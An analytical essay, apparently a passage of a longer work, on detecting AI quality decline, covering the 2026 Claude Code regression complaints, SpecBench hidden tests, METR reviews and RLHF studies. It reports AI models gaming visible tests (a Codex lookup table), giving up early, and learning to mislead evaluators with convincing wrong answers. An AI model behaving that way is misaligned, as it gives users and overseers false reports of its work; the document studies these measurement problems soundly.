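Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director who audited Claude Code, posted a complaint on its GitHub page in early April 2026. It drew on her team's logs of 6,852 sessions, with 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command). According to InfoQ's (2026) summary, Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and was reasoning less deeply. Her team also had a script to detect when Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. TechRadar reported that the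 script detected no cases in early March and about ten a day afterwards.

PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reported Laurenzo's statement that the result was replicable with the same prompt. A repeated test of that kind would have been better evidence than the counts, which came from logs of ordinary work. She described her team's work as consistent and highly complex, but changes in the tasks could still have affected the counts. It is awkward that Claude wrote the analysis of its own declining competence, but this doesn't make the counts wrong.

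The key measurement was the length of the model's reasoning. Claude Code stopped displaying the reasoning in early March, so the report estimated its length from that of a signature attached to each reasoning block. The two lengths were closely correlated wherever both were available. By this estimate, the typical block shrank by 67%, from about 2,200 characters around the start of February to 720 by the end of the month.

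Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, replied on GitHub and on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. But he named two other changes that would have shortened the reasoning. On 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think. On 3 March, the team lowered the default effort setting to medium, which he called the best balance of quality, speed and cost for most users. Users could raise it again.

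The 9 February change undermines the audit's main comparison. The audit's baseline ran from 30 January to 8 February, so the later figures come from a newer model with a different method for setting how long it reasons. A shorter reasoning block from one model does not necessarily mean worse work than a longer block from another. The report therefore fails the version check, at least for this measurement, but the complaints about unfinished work do not depend on that measurement.

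Other users made the same kind of mistake with benchmarks when they cited falling scores as confirmation. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the runs had used different sets of tests. Techzine reported that he saw only small differences where the tests overlapped. Thariq Shihipar, of the Claude Code team, denied that Anthropic weakened its models to cope with heavy demand.

Many users did not accept these replies. A Hacker News commenter who claimed to have written the report said the problem remained at maximum effort, even when the model could not choose how long to think. Others suspected that people had simply come to expect more, and one commenter replied that Claude had just done much worse on a task it had handled two weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company.

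In late April, Anthropic confirmed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the product had got worse and traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Less reasoning, and slightly worse results in Anthropic's own tests |
| A bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive work, odd choices of tool |
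| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The company had lowered the effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. The company added notices on how to change the setting, but most users kept the default.

The bug came from an attempt to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. Claude Code should have cleared the old reasoning once, but it kept clearing reasoning at every turn, so the model continued to act with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions.

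The brevity instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in a final response unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no decline. It found the 3% drop only later, when it removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests.

This explanation showed that the users were right in general, but it fits the audit less well than most accounts suggest. The brevity instruction went out at least ten days after Laurenzo published, so it can't have caused anything she recorded. Nolan still presented it as part of the explanation for her findings. Most of the estimated fall in reasoning length happened in February, before any of the three changes, and the launch of Opus 4.6 explains it better. Of the three, only the lower effort setting was in force for most of March, when her script began to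 catch Claude stopping early. The claim that the trouble persisted at maximum effort remains unexplained, except perhaps by the bug in its last days.

Willison (2026) took Anthropic's account to mean that the faults lay not in the models but in the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. The main evidence for this is Anthropic's statement that the API, which programmers use to send requests directly to the model, was unaffected. If so, a user could have found the fault by sending the same prompts through the API with the effort set to high. One commenter had asked the report's author for this comparison.

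### Faults behind a fixed model name

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs from the summer of 2025. Direct access to a dated model version would not have helped, because Anthropic's own servers were at fault.

On 5 August the company began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misdirected. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misdirected. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a few people had a bad experience throughout while others noticed nothing.

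From 25 August, a faulty configuration made the model pick tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious errors appeared in code. New code released at about the same time triggered an old bug in a compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chips. This bug sometimes excluded the most probable next token.

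None of these faults changed what the models had learned. But they changed the models' output while the names stayed the same, so a version number alone does not prove that the service is unchanged. The symptoms also differed from those of a model that does less than it can. A stray Thai word suggests a broken server, but a habit of stopping early could come from settings, training or a server that handles requests badly.

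Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. Seven months later, its tests again failed to reproduce the problems users reported. Staff were often using builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug in most sessions. A company's report that it can find no regression is therefore weak evidence against one, even if the company is sincere.

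### What damage from training would look like

Neither the Arena votes nor the Claude Code complaints show that training had harmed a model. The Arena models received no further training between the early and late votes. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic restored the effort setting, repaired the bug and deleted the instruction without retraining a model. Output at medium effort still counts as degraded under the definition used here, because the same frozen model did better at high effort, but a product decision caused the degradation.

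When a model skips the reading and declares itself finished, the behaviour alone does not show whether the cause is training on a reward for looking finished, a low effort setting or a missing record of earlier reasoning. Training on such a reward would be expected to produce this behaviour, which is why a commenter in the thread under bcherny's reply blamed RLHF, and probably why Nolan retold the case in an article about misalignment and reward hacking.

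These faults explain a change over a few weeks, but they do not rule out that the model has taken shortcuts since its release. Several people in the same thread complained that Claude models took similar shortcuts in other companies' software, which Claude Code's bugs could not have affected. These complaints are anecdotes, and users' rising standards could explain some of them, but they are a reason not to treat Anthropic's explanation as complete.

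To find evidence that training damaged a model, a tester has to start with two versions that are both still available. The tester would run them on the same prompts, with the same tools, system prompt and effort, and have people compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. If the newer version loses on tasks where the older one did well, the models themselves differ. The reward may not be the cause, because the newer version may be smaller or its pretraining may have used different text. To show that the reward was the cause, the tester would want versions saved at successive points in the same training run, with true quality falling as the proxy reward rises. Companies seldom release these for commercial models, so an outsider can usually conclude only that the new version is worse.

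### A protocol with frozen references

Most people who argued about Claude Code in April had nothing to compare it with. The report's author warned other users that the program deletes its session logs after a few weeks unless they change a setting. Users need to save records for comparison before anything goes wrong.

A frozen reference set should contain the prompts, answers and any necessary files for several dozen tasks that represent the work the model is for. It should also include a few answers from another model, preferably an open-weight one that nobody can withdraw or alter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu point out that stored answers are an even better reference than a stored model because they also hold the task fixed.

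The log should record the date, exact model name, software version, effort setting, tools and any visible part of the system prompt for each saved answer, along with the amount of reasoning if the service reports it. Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic* reports that Laurenzo asked Anthropic to show the number of reasoning tokens for each request, which would have saved her from having to estimate it.

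*Re-run the old prompts.* When a complaint arrives, run them several times in the product, then through the API with every setting stated explicitly, since a default may have changed. If another company's cloud offers the same model, try it there too. In August 2025, misdirected requests peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service but only 0.18% on Amazon's. The pattern of results narrows down the cause:

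| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| New answers are as good as the saved ones | Harder prompts or a stricter judge |
| Worse in the product, but not through the API | The product's settings or software |
| Worse through one provider, but not another | A fault in that provider's servers |
| An old snapshot does as well as before, but its successor does worse | A difference between the models, possibly due to training |

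A small set of prompts will detect only a large decline. Suppose the model used to pass 70% of the tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%, at the usual 5% level of significance, a tester needs about 90 independent runs of each version. Detecting a fall to 67% takes about 3,800 runs of each version. A three-point drop is roughly what Anthropic found after removing its brevity instruction, so it is not surprising that earlier tests missed it. Using the same prompts for both versions somewhat reduces the number of runs needed.

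The judge should see the old and new answers together, in random order and without labels, and say which is better. The judge should also say separately whether each answer is acceptable, because one answer can still be better than the other when both fall below what people now need.

Someone who has only acceptance rates from different dates can still correct them using the stored reference answers. Suppose people accepted 85% of an assistant's answers in January and 73% in July, while their acceptance of the reference answers fell from 80% to 71%. The reference answers have not changed, so nine points of the twelve-point fall probably come from the judges, leaving three to explain. The uncorrected figure is also worth keeping, because if the users' work now demands more than it did in January, the assistant is less useful to them even though it has not declined.

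## Measuring quality apart from the optimised score

Comparing old and new answers side by side works only if the judge can tell which is better, and training may have taught the model to produce whatever that judge mistakes for quality. A measure of quality therefore has to be independent of the training reward. Take the proxy reward *P* = *X* + *Z* again, where *X* is true quality, but this time without assuming that the error *Z* is random. A tester uses another measure, *M* = *X* + *W*, which has an error of its own. After training has raised *P*,

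change in *M* = change in *X* + change in *W*

*M* need not be very accurate. If *W* is random, a larger sample averages it out, and if *W* is constant, it cancels when the tester compares two versions. But a common cause of *W* and *Z* can bias the comparison. For example, if the reward model and the tester's judges both overrate confident prose, training that makes the model sound more confident will raise *M* even if *X* has not changed.

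### Approval without correctness

Quick ratings from people are often not an independent check on a reward model's score, because the reward model learned from similar people working under similar pressure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a set averaging 34 tests.

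The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes for each program. None of them knew whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts. RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, but the evaluators approved of its work more often and caught fewer of the mistakes.

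| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, reward model based on verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

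In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. The readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they had not become careless. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes started in favour of one answer and ended in favour of the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The incorrect programs became harder to follow, so the students relied on their own simple tests instead of following the logic, and the programs tended to pass those tests.

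The programming result came from training that was closer to RLVR with a weak checker than to ordinary RLHF, because no person rated programs during training. Wen and colleagues instead used the two easiest tests as the reward, since students in a pilot study had written about that many simple tests for each program.

A further experiment helps distinguish degradation from a capability limit. When the researchers rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. So the models had room to improve, and training with the imperfect reward had not produced that improvement. This does not show that the RLHF-trained versions could have given better answers with different prompts.

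The models in these experiments had 7 billion parameters and are weak by current standards, so the percentages are out of date. Later work has found approval and misleading language rising together in other settings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In the paper's marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that mislead while being literally true. This fits the earlier result, but the test counted suspect language, not wrong verdicts.

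The judge should have something that the training graders lacked. In the reading task, the correct answers came from three to five people working without a time limit. A reference answer or the means to run the code can serve the same purpose.

### Hidden tests for code

Tests that the model has never seen are the obvious independent measure for code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests to assess coding agents, which are models that write files, run programs and revise their work over many steps. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. An agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check a single feature. The hidden tests combine features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program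 can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

The researchers subtract one pass rate from the other:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

In these experiments, agents revised their code to pass the visible tests, and in some set-ups software kept the best-scoring version. The optimisation came from this process, not from training the models. The roughly 2,000 runs covered OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source tool running models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Nearly all the models scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Models that did worse on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had larger gaps between visible and hidden scores, but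 even the strongest had a gap. Claude Code's was between 43 and 48 points under each of the three search methods.

Large programs had the worst gaps, reaching 100 points among tasks over 25,000 lines, compared with at most 21 points among those under 10,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size was only a rough predictor (*R*² = 0.21).

In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler. It wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for every visible test and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, but the search software selected it over the genuine compiler because of its higher visible score. The hidden tests showed that the table was useless as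 a compiler, but only the discarded compiler showed that Codex could do better. That was a single success, and a firm claim of degradation would need several.

Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and never built the shared parts that would let them work together. For this reason, one database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

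The hidden pass rate is a better measure of quality than the gap between it and the visible score, because the gap only measures how much the visible score overstates the program's quality. Some compilers in the experiment had a gap of zero because they did not work at all.

### What a gap between tests can mean

Suppose that an agent's program passes 92% of the visible tests and 61% of the hidden ones (both figures are invented). Anyone deciding whether to use the program should go by the 61%. It is tempting to attribute the other 31 points to gaming, but an honest agent could produce the same result. Imagine that each feature works 92% of the time, that failures are independent, and that every hidden test uses six features. The chance that all six work is

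0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61

These numbers can arise without a shortcut. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, most visible scores were closer to 100%, so this calculation can't explain the largest gaps by itself. But visible tests seldom cover everything a feature has to do, and the faults they miss will compound in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which their evidence does not fully support. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were due to inability. The researchers also showed the agents some tests that combined features. On one database task, the gap then fell from 35 points to 9, as it should if the agent had been able to do the work but had lacked a reason to. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks, where the researchers concluded that the combinations may simply be hard.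 Even the database result is ambiguous, because harder visible tests can narrow the gap by lowering the visible score, without any improvement in the program.

A low hidden score indicates that the work is poor but not why, and sometimes the measure itself is at fault. In a discussion of coding benchmarks, OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. A measure can also be too blunt to detect small gains. In an earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues, agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, and 73.8% of the attempts made the program faster in isolation without making the full training job faster. The researchers counted all of these as reward hacking. But if a program accounts for 1% of a job's running time, doubling its speed saves only half a percent of the total, which could easily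 be lost in measurement noise.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. In open-source software, a project's maintainers judge this when they choose which contributions to merge. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with fitness to merge in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects and hid the tests that the human contributors had written for them. The agent passed those tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. Reviewers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks. None was fit to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

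| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Faults outside the core function were about as common in passing attempts as in failing ones, though four attempts are too few to be sure. The passing attempts still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish them, while the human contributors needed 1.3 hours on average for the whole tasks. But the reviewers were not maintainers of the two projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code.

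METR (2026) corrected both weaknesses in a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and they did not know who had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections reflect changing or inconsistent standards. METR therefore divided every model's approval rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

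After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24.2 points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The exact figure depends on the 68% baseline, which is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so an adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR left this uncertainty out of its published error margins.

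The maintainers rejected patches that had poor style or did not follow the project's conventions, broke other code, or did not solve the problem. The mix of these reasons changed between models, which a single pass rate would not show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases in which a passing patch did not do its basic job. Claude Opus 4 had fewer outright failures and more patches whose only fault was code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. GPT-5 wrote markedly worse code by this standard than the Anthropic models.

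METR explicitly does not claim that the models were unable to satisfy a maintainer. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thought better prompting would probably fix many of the faults. The study therefore measures how much work is left for the user, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done that work itself. The latest models it tested are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

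Counting how many AI contributions real projects accept would be easier, but the results are harder to interpret. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined contributions in which agents had reorganised existing code. Maintainers merged 73.5% of them, including many that added new warnings from an automatic quality checker. Rejections are no easier to interpret, because some have other causes than poor code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 17.3% of 306 rejected fixes had just gone inactive. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers close a contribution because it looks AI-generated, or because they refuse to review AI code at all. Hiding the author, as METR did, removes much of this last problem.

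### Comparing prose

An essay has no hidden tests. A tester can show a judge two answers to the same prompt and count how often each version wins, but the longer answer may win because of its length. A length-controlled win rate is an estimate of how often a version would win if both answers were equally long. One way to calculate it is to fit an equation to the individual comparisons. Let *p* be the probability that the new version wins, and let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be the lengths of the new and old answers:

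log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* log (*L*₁ / *L*₂)

The coefficient *b* measures how strongly the judge favours length, and *a* is what remains when the lengths are equal. The length-controlled win rate is then 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*)). Suppose the new version wins 60% of the time, its answers are typically 1.5 times as long, and *b* is 1. The left side is log (0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, and the length term is also log 1.5. So *a* is zero, the controlled win rate is 50%, and length accounts for the whole advantage. The calculation requires pairs with different length ratios, because if every new answer were exactly 1.5 times as long as the old one, no equation could separate the effect of length from that of the model.

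Controlling for length can hide unfinished work. If a model leaves out half of what the user needs, its answers will be short, and the correction will credit it with wins it might have had at full length. A longer answer, meanwhile, may have deserved to win because it contained more of value. The tester should report win rates with and without the correction and, where possible, ask both versions of the model for answers of the same length.

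### How many comparisons are enough

Whatever the judge is like, a small sample can produce a misleading winner. Suppose that a new version wins 110 of 200 paired comparisons, or 55%, with no ties. The 95% interval is

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.48 to 0.62

Because this range includes 50%, the test does not justify reporting an improvement or a decline, though it does rule out a large difference, such as the new version winning two times in three. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% needs about 780 prompts. Collecting four verdicts on each of the 200 prompts is not a substitute, because verdicts on the same prompt tend to agree and so add less information than new prompts would.

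### Naming the faults in "AI slop"

A win rate gives no indication of what is wrong with the losing text. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to make complaints about prose more specific. "Slop" is a popular word for poor text that seems to come from an AI, and people who use it may mean very different things. The researchers asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what they meant by the word, and sorted the answers into seven categories under three themes:

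- Usefulness of the information: too little substance for the length (density), or material that does not bear on the task (relevance).
- Quality of the information: false claims (factuality), or a slanted or missing point of view (bias).
- Style: repetition and stock patterns (structure), poor organisation (coherence), and unsuitable or needlessly wordy language (tone).

Three professional copy-editors then marked faults in news articles and in short answers to search queries. Between 64% and 80% of the passages highlighted by pairs of editors overlapped, but the editors did not agree on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Raw agreement rates can be misleading because two editors who each call 36% of texts slop, about the average here, would agree on 54% of texts by chance.

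Kappa can look unduly low when one label is rare, so Shaib and colleagues also used Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this. Agreement on the overall label was still poor to fair, from 0.07 to 0.21. It was much better for some specific faults: 0.75 for factuality, 0.73 for bias, 0.55 for density and 0.51 for coherence. It was only 0.24 for relevance and tone, and 0.15 for structure. Texts with more faults marked were more likely to get the slop label, with a correlation of 0.63. A tester will therefore get more consistent results by asking editors to mark false claims and empty passages than by asking whether a text is slop.

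The faults that mattered depended on the purpose of the text. News articles were more likely to be labelled slop if they were biased or had poor coherence, tone, density or relevance. In the short answers, factual mistakes and poor structure mattered most. These faults don't show whether a person or a model wrote the text, since the editors also found such faults in articles written by people.

Models were poor substitutes for the editors. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the same guide, and the models labelled 3% to 8% of the texts slop, compared with about 35% for people. The models identified at most 12% of the texts that people had labelled slop. When GPT-5 was asked to highlight the faulty passages, precision (the share of its highlighting that matched the editors') and recall (the share of the editors' highlighting that it found) were both below 0.2.

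The researchers found GPT-5's results more encouraging when they asked it about one category at a time, but these results are very weak evidence that it can tell which articles have faults. GPT-5 found at least one fault in 80% of articles, and the editors did so in 82%. Its precision and recall in picking out the articles the editors had faulted were 0.81 and 0.83. Picking 80% of the articles at random would give an expected precision of about 0.82 and recall of about 0.80. Newer models may be better judges, but a tester should check them against people before relying on them.

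Scores for separate qualities can also reveal a decline that an average hides. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, rated models on conversations with simulated users who wanted emotional support. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale. The average of nine qualities fell by only 0.32, mostly because of that one score. The judges were other models, which agreed only weakly with human raters, so the size of the decline is less certain than the danger of relying on the average.

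### Checking research work

A program can check some parts of a research report, but only an expert can assess others. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks checks by how well they resist gaming. It places running code or a physical experiment above checking a report's claims against its citations, which it places above asking a model trained as a verifier. The survey also describes a "reliability cliff", where agreement with the truth falls sharply once a reward is no longer mechanically checkable.

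It makes sense to start with the most reliable checks, which are rerunning the analysis from the raw data, recomputing the main figures, and opening a random sample of the cited sources to see whether they support the claims. Even if 20 sampled citations all turn out to be sound, as many as 14% of the rest could still be wrong, at the 95% confidence level. Judging whether the question was worth asking and whether the method suited it takes an expert who has enough time and does not know who wrote the report. This judgement will be the least reproducible part of the assessment, but it is needed because a report can pass all the mechanical checks and still be trivial.

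### Keeping a measure independent

A hidden measure can leak to the system being tested. In METR's 2025 study, the agent several times found the human solution on GitHub, and the researchers had to exclude those runs. Zhao and colleagues tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed, under human supervision, against a public collection of over 900 C programs. It passed 97.8% of their visible tests and 83.3% of their 299 hidden ones. Most of the failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the public collection does not test for. But 150 of the hidden tests came from that collection. If the compiler passed all 150, as its record suggests, it passed only about 66% of the others.

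Repeated use also makes a measure less reliable, even if the model never sees the tests. Suppose a developer scores 50 versions of a model on 100 hidden tests and releases the best one. If every version would pass 60% in the long run, and chance affects each score independently, the winner will still score about 71%. The developer needs fresh tests to find out that the winner is no better than the other versions.

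*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that checks on code, like reward models, need updating as the model improves. To detect when a check is failing, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that the developer regularly compare the proxy reward with independent expert judgements on a specified set of tasks, and investigate if the reward is rising while its relationship to those judgements weakens. This takes expert time, and the judgements have to stay out of training because they become part of the proxy once the developer uses them to reward the model.

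## Testing whether the model could have done better

Once a tester has a measure of quality that training did not optimise, they can compare the delivered work with other work from the same model. The easiest way to get other work is to send a second message. The hardest is to retrain the model, which requires access to its parameters or a commercial fine-tuning service. The tester can stop at the first clear, repeatable improvement, but any of these tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

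### Asking again

The obvious first step is to repeat the request with the requirement spelled out. Huang and colleagues did this with the emotional-support conversations in which GPT-5 held back advice less often than GPT-4.1 had. They ran 30 scenarios under an ordinary support prompt, then again with an added instruction to reflect and validate the user's feelings and not to advise unless asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' restraint from 1 to 10. These are the results for five of the nine models:

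| Model | Default | With the instruction | Average gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 9.02 | 0.75 (−0.10 to 1.47) |
| GPT-5 | 5.91 | 9.32 | 3.46 (2.71 to 4.19) |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.53 | 9.63 | 2.10 (1.53 to 2.67) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.63 | 9.58 | 0.95 (0.60 to 1.28) |
| GLM-5 | 8.70 | 9.70 | 1.00 (0.67 to 1.35) |

A one-sentence instruction can't teach a model to listen, so GPT-5 must already have been able to hold back. When both models were given the instruction, GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4.1. This comparison is fairer than the one Huang and colleagues emphasise, which gives the instruction only to GPT-5.

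The size of the recovery depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5 gained 1.67 points when GPT-5.4 scored the same conversations and 1.50 when GLM-5 did. Both gains are clearly above zero, but less than half the gain under Claude's scores. All three judges gave the instructed replies high marks, but Claude gave GPT-5's default replies 5.91, while the other two gave them between 8.1 and 8.5, which left much less room for improvement.

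The instruction also gave GPT-5 a rule for when not to give advice, although the score is supposed to reflect whether a model can work this out unaided. The test shows that GPT-5 can hold back when told to, but not whether it can recognise for itself a user who only wants to be heard. A tester could check this by including users who would welcome advice and asking the model to decide which kind of user it is talking to.

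In the body of the paper, Huang and colleagues call the suppression "training-induced" and suggest that RLHF pushed helpfulness too far. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they claim only that GPT-5's default behaviour suppresses an ability that an instruction can restore. They add that nobody can attribute this to a particular training procedure without access to the training.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, found a similar recovery in a different kind of task. He gave four models six business statistics that could not establish cause and effect. In one, firms that had adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs on average, but those firms may also have differed in size or industry. At least 91.7% of each model's answers named a specific problem of this kind when the prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationship, compared with 6.7%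 to 18.3% when it asked for advice to use at a management meeting.

Okumura then replied to each piece of advice with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships". The share of GPT-5.5's answers that named a specific problem rose from 13.3% to 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose the least, from 6.7% to 73.3%.

The models can list reasons to doubt a causal claim, but they usually leave them out when a manager wants a recommendation. It is less clear whether they can tell when doubt is warranted. In all six scenarios the evidence was too weak to support the causal claim, so a model that raised doubts whenever someone mentioned causation would have scored just as well. Including a few statistics from properly controlled experiments would have shown whether the models were doing this. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the four models tested. Okumura's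 own scores matched its verdicts on 90% of 50 sampled answers, but all 50 were practical advice from Opus 4.7.

The first request can make as much difference as the follow-up. Nearly all the cautious answers to managers came from one scenario, in which the user asked how the company should judge the evidence. In the other five, the user asked what to do or how to present a decision, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. Okumura noticed this pattern only afterwards, and the scenarios also differed in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that a tester should vary the wording of the first request before attributing a poor answer to the model.

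A more explicit request can also give away part of the answer, which would break the rule against extra information. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. Similarly, "check that the program handles empty files" is a fair reminder if the specification already mentioned empty files, but it gives away part of the answer if the hard part of the task was to think of that case.

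One way to check whether the new prompt itself supplies the missing ability is to give it to a much weaker model. If the weaker model improves as much, the ability probably comes from the prompt. Sending the original prompt several more times also helps, since a second attempt may be better just by luck.

A model may have the ability even if a clearer request does not improve its output. Another wording may work, or the model may have ignored the instruction, as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 mostly did when Chen, Zaharia and Zou told it to write out its steps. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden when a suitable prompt exists but the tester does not know it.

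### Asking the model to find its own mistakes

The next test is to give the model its own answer and ask what is wrong with it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worked out how to compare a model's ability to recognise flaws with its ability to avoid them. They trained models at OpenAI to do three jobs:

- generation: answer a question, usually by summarising one aspect of a passage
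- discrimination: judge whether an answer contains any flaw
- critique: describe a flaw in words

The researchers trained each model on generation, discrimination and critique together, so a difference between the three could not come from giving one job to a better model. They put the three on a common scale by measuring the quality of the resulting answers. The generation score is the average quality of a single answer. The discrimination score is the average quality when the model draws two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed. For critique, the model criticises each of two answers, a person judges whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is kept.

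Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. Two independent answers are both right 36% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If the model picks the right one in three quarters of those mixed pairs, its accuracy is

0.36 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.72

The generator-discriminator gap is therefore 12 points, and perfect selection would make it 24. If choosing by critiques gave 66% accuracy, the generator-critique gap would be 6 points. The remaining 6 points would be the critique-discriminator gap, which represents flaws the model can detect but not explain.

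Saunders and colleagues found positive generator-discriminator and generator-critique gaps wherever the models could do the task at all. The models therefore had information about quality that they did not fully use in their first answers. The critique-discriminator gap was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and a reading-comprehension test. On summaries, it did not shrink as the models became more capable.

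A model may be able to point out a mistake that it could not have avoided, because recognising a mistake is often much easier than avoiding it. In the logic puzzle, the model had to make each variable true or false so that every condition on a list held. Anyone can check a proposed solution by going down the list, but finding one may take a long search. A correct self-criticism is therefore only a reason to test whether the model could have done better. A revised answer that scores higher on an independent measure is evidence that it could have.

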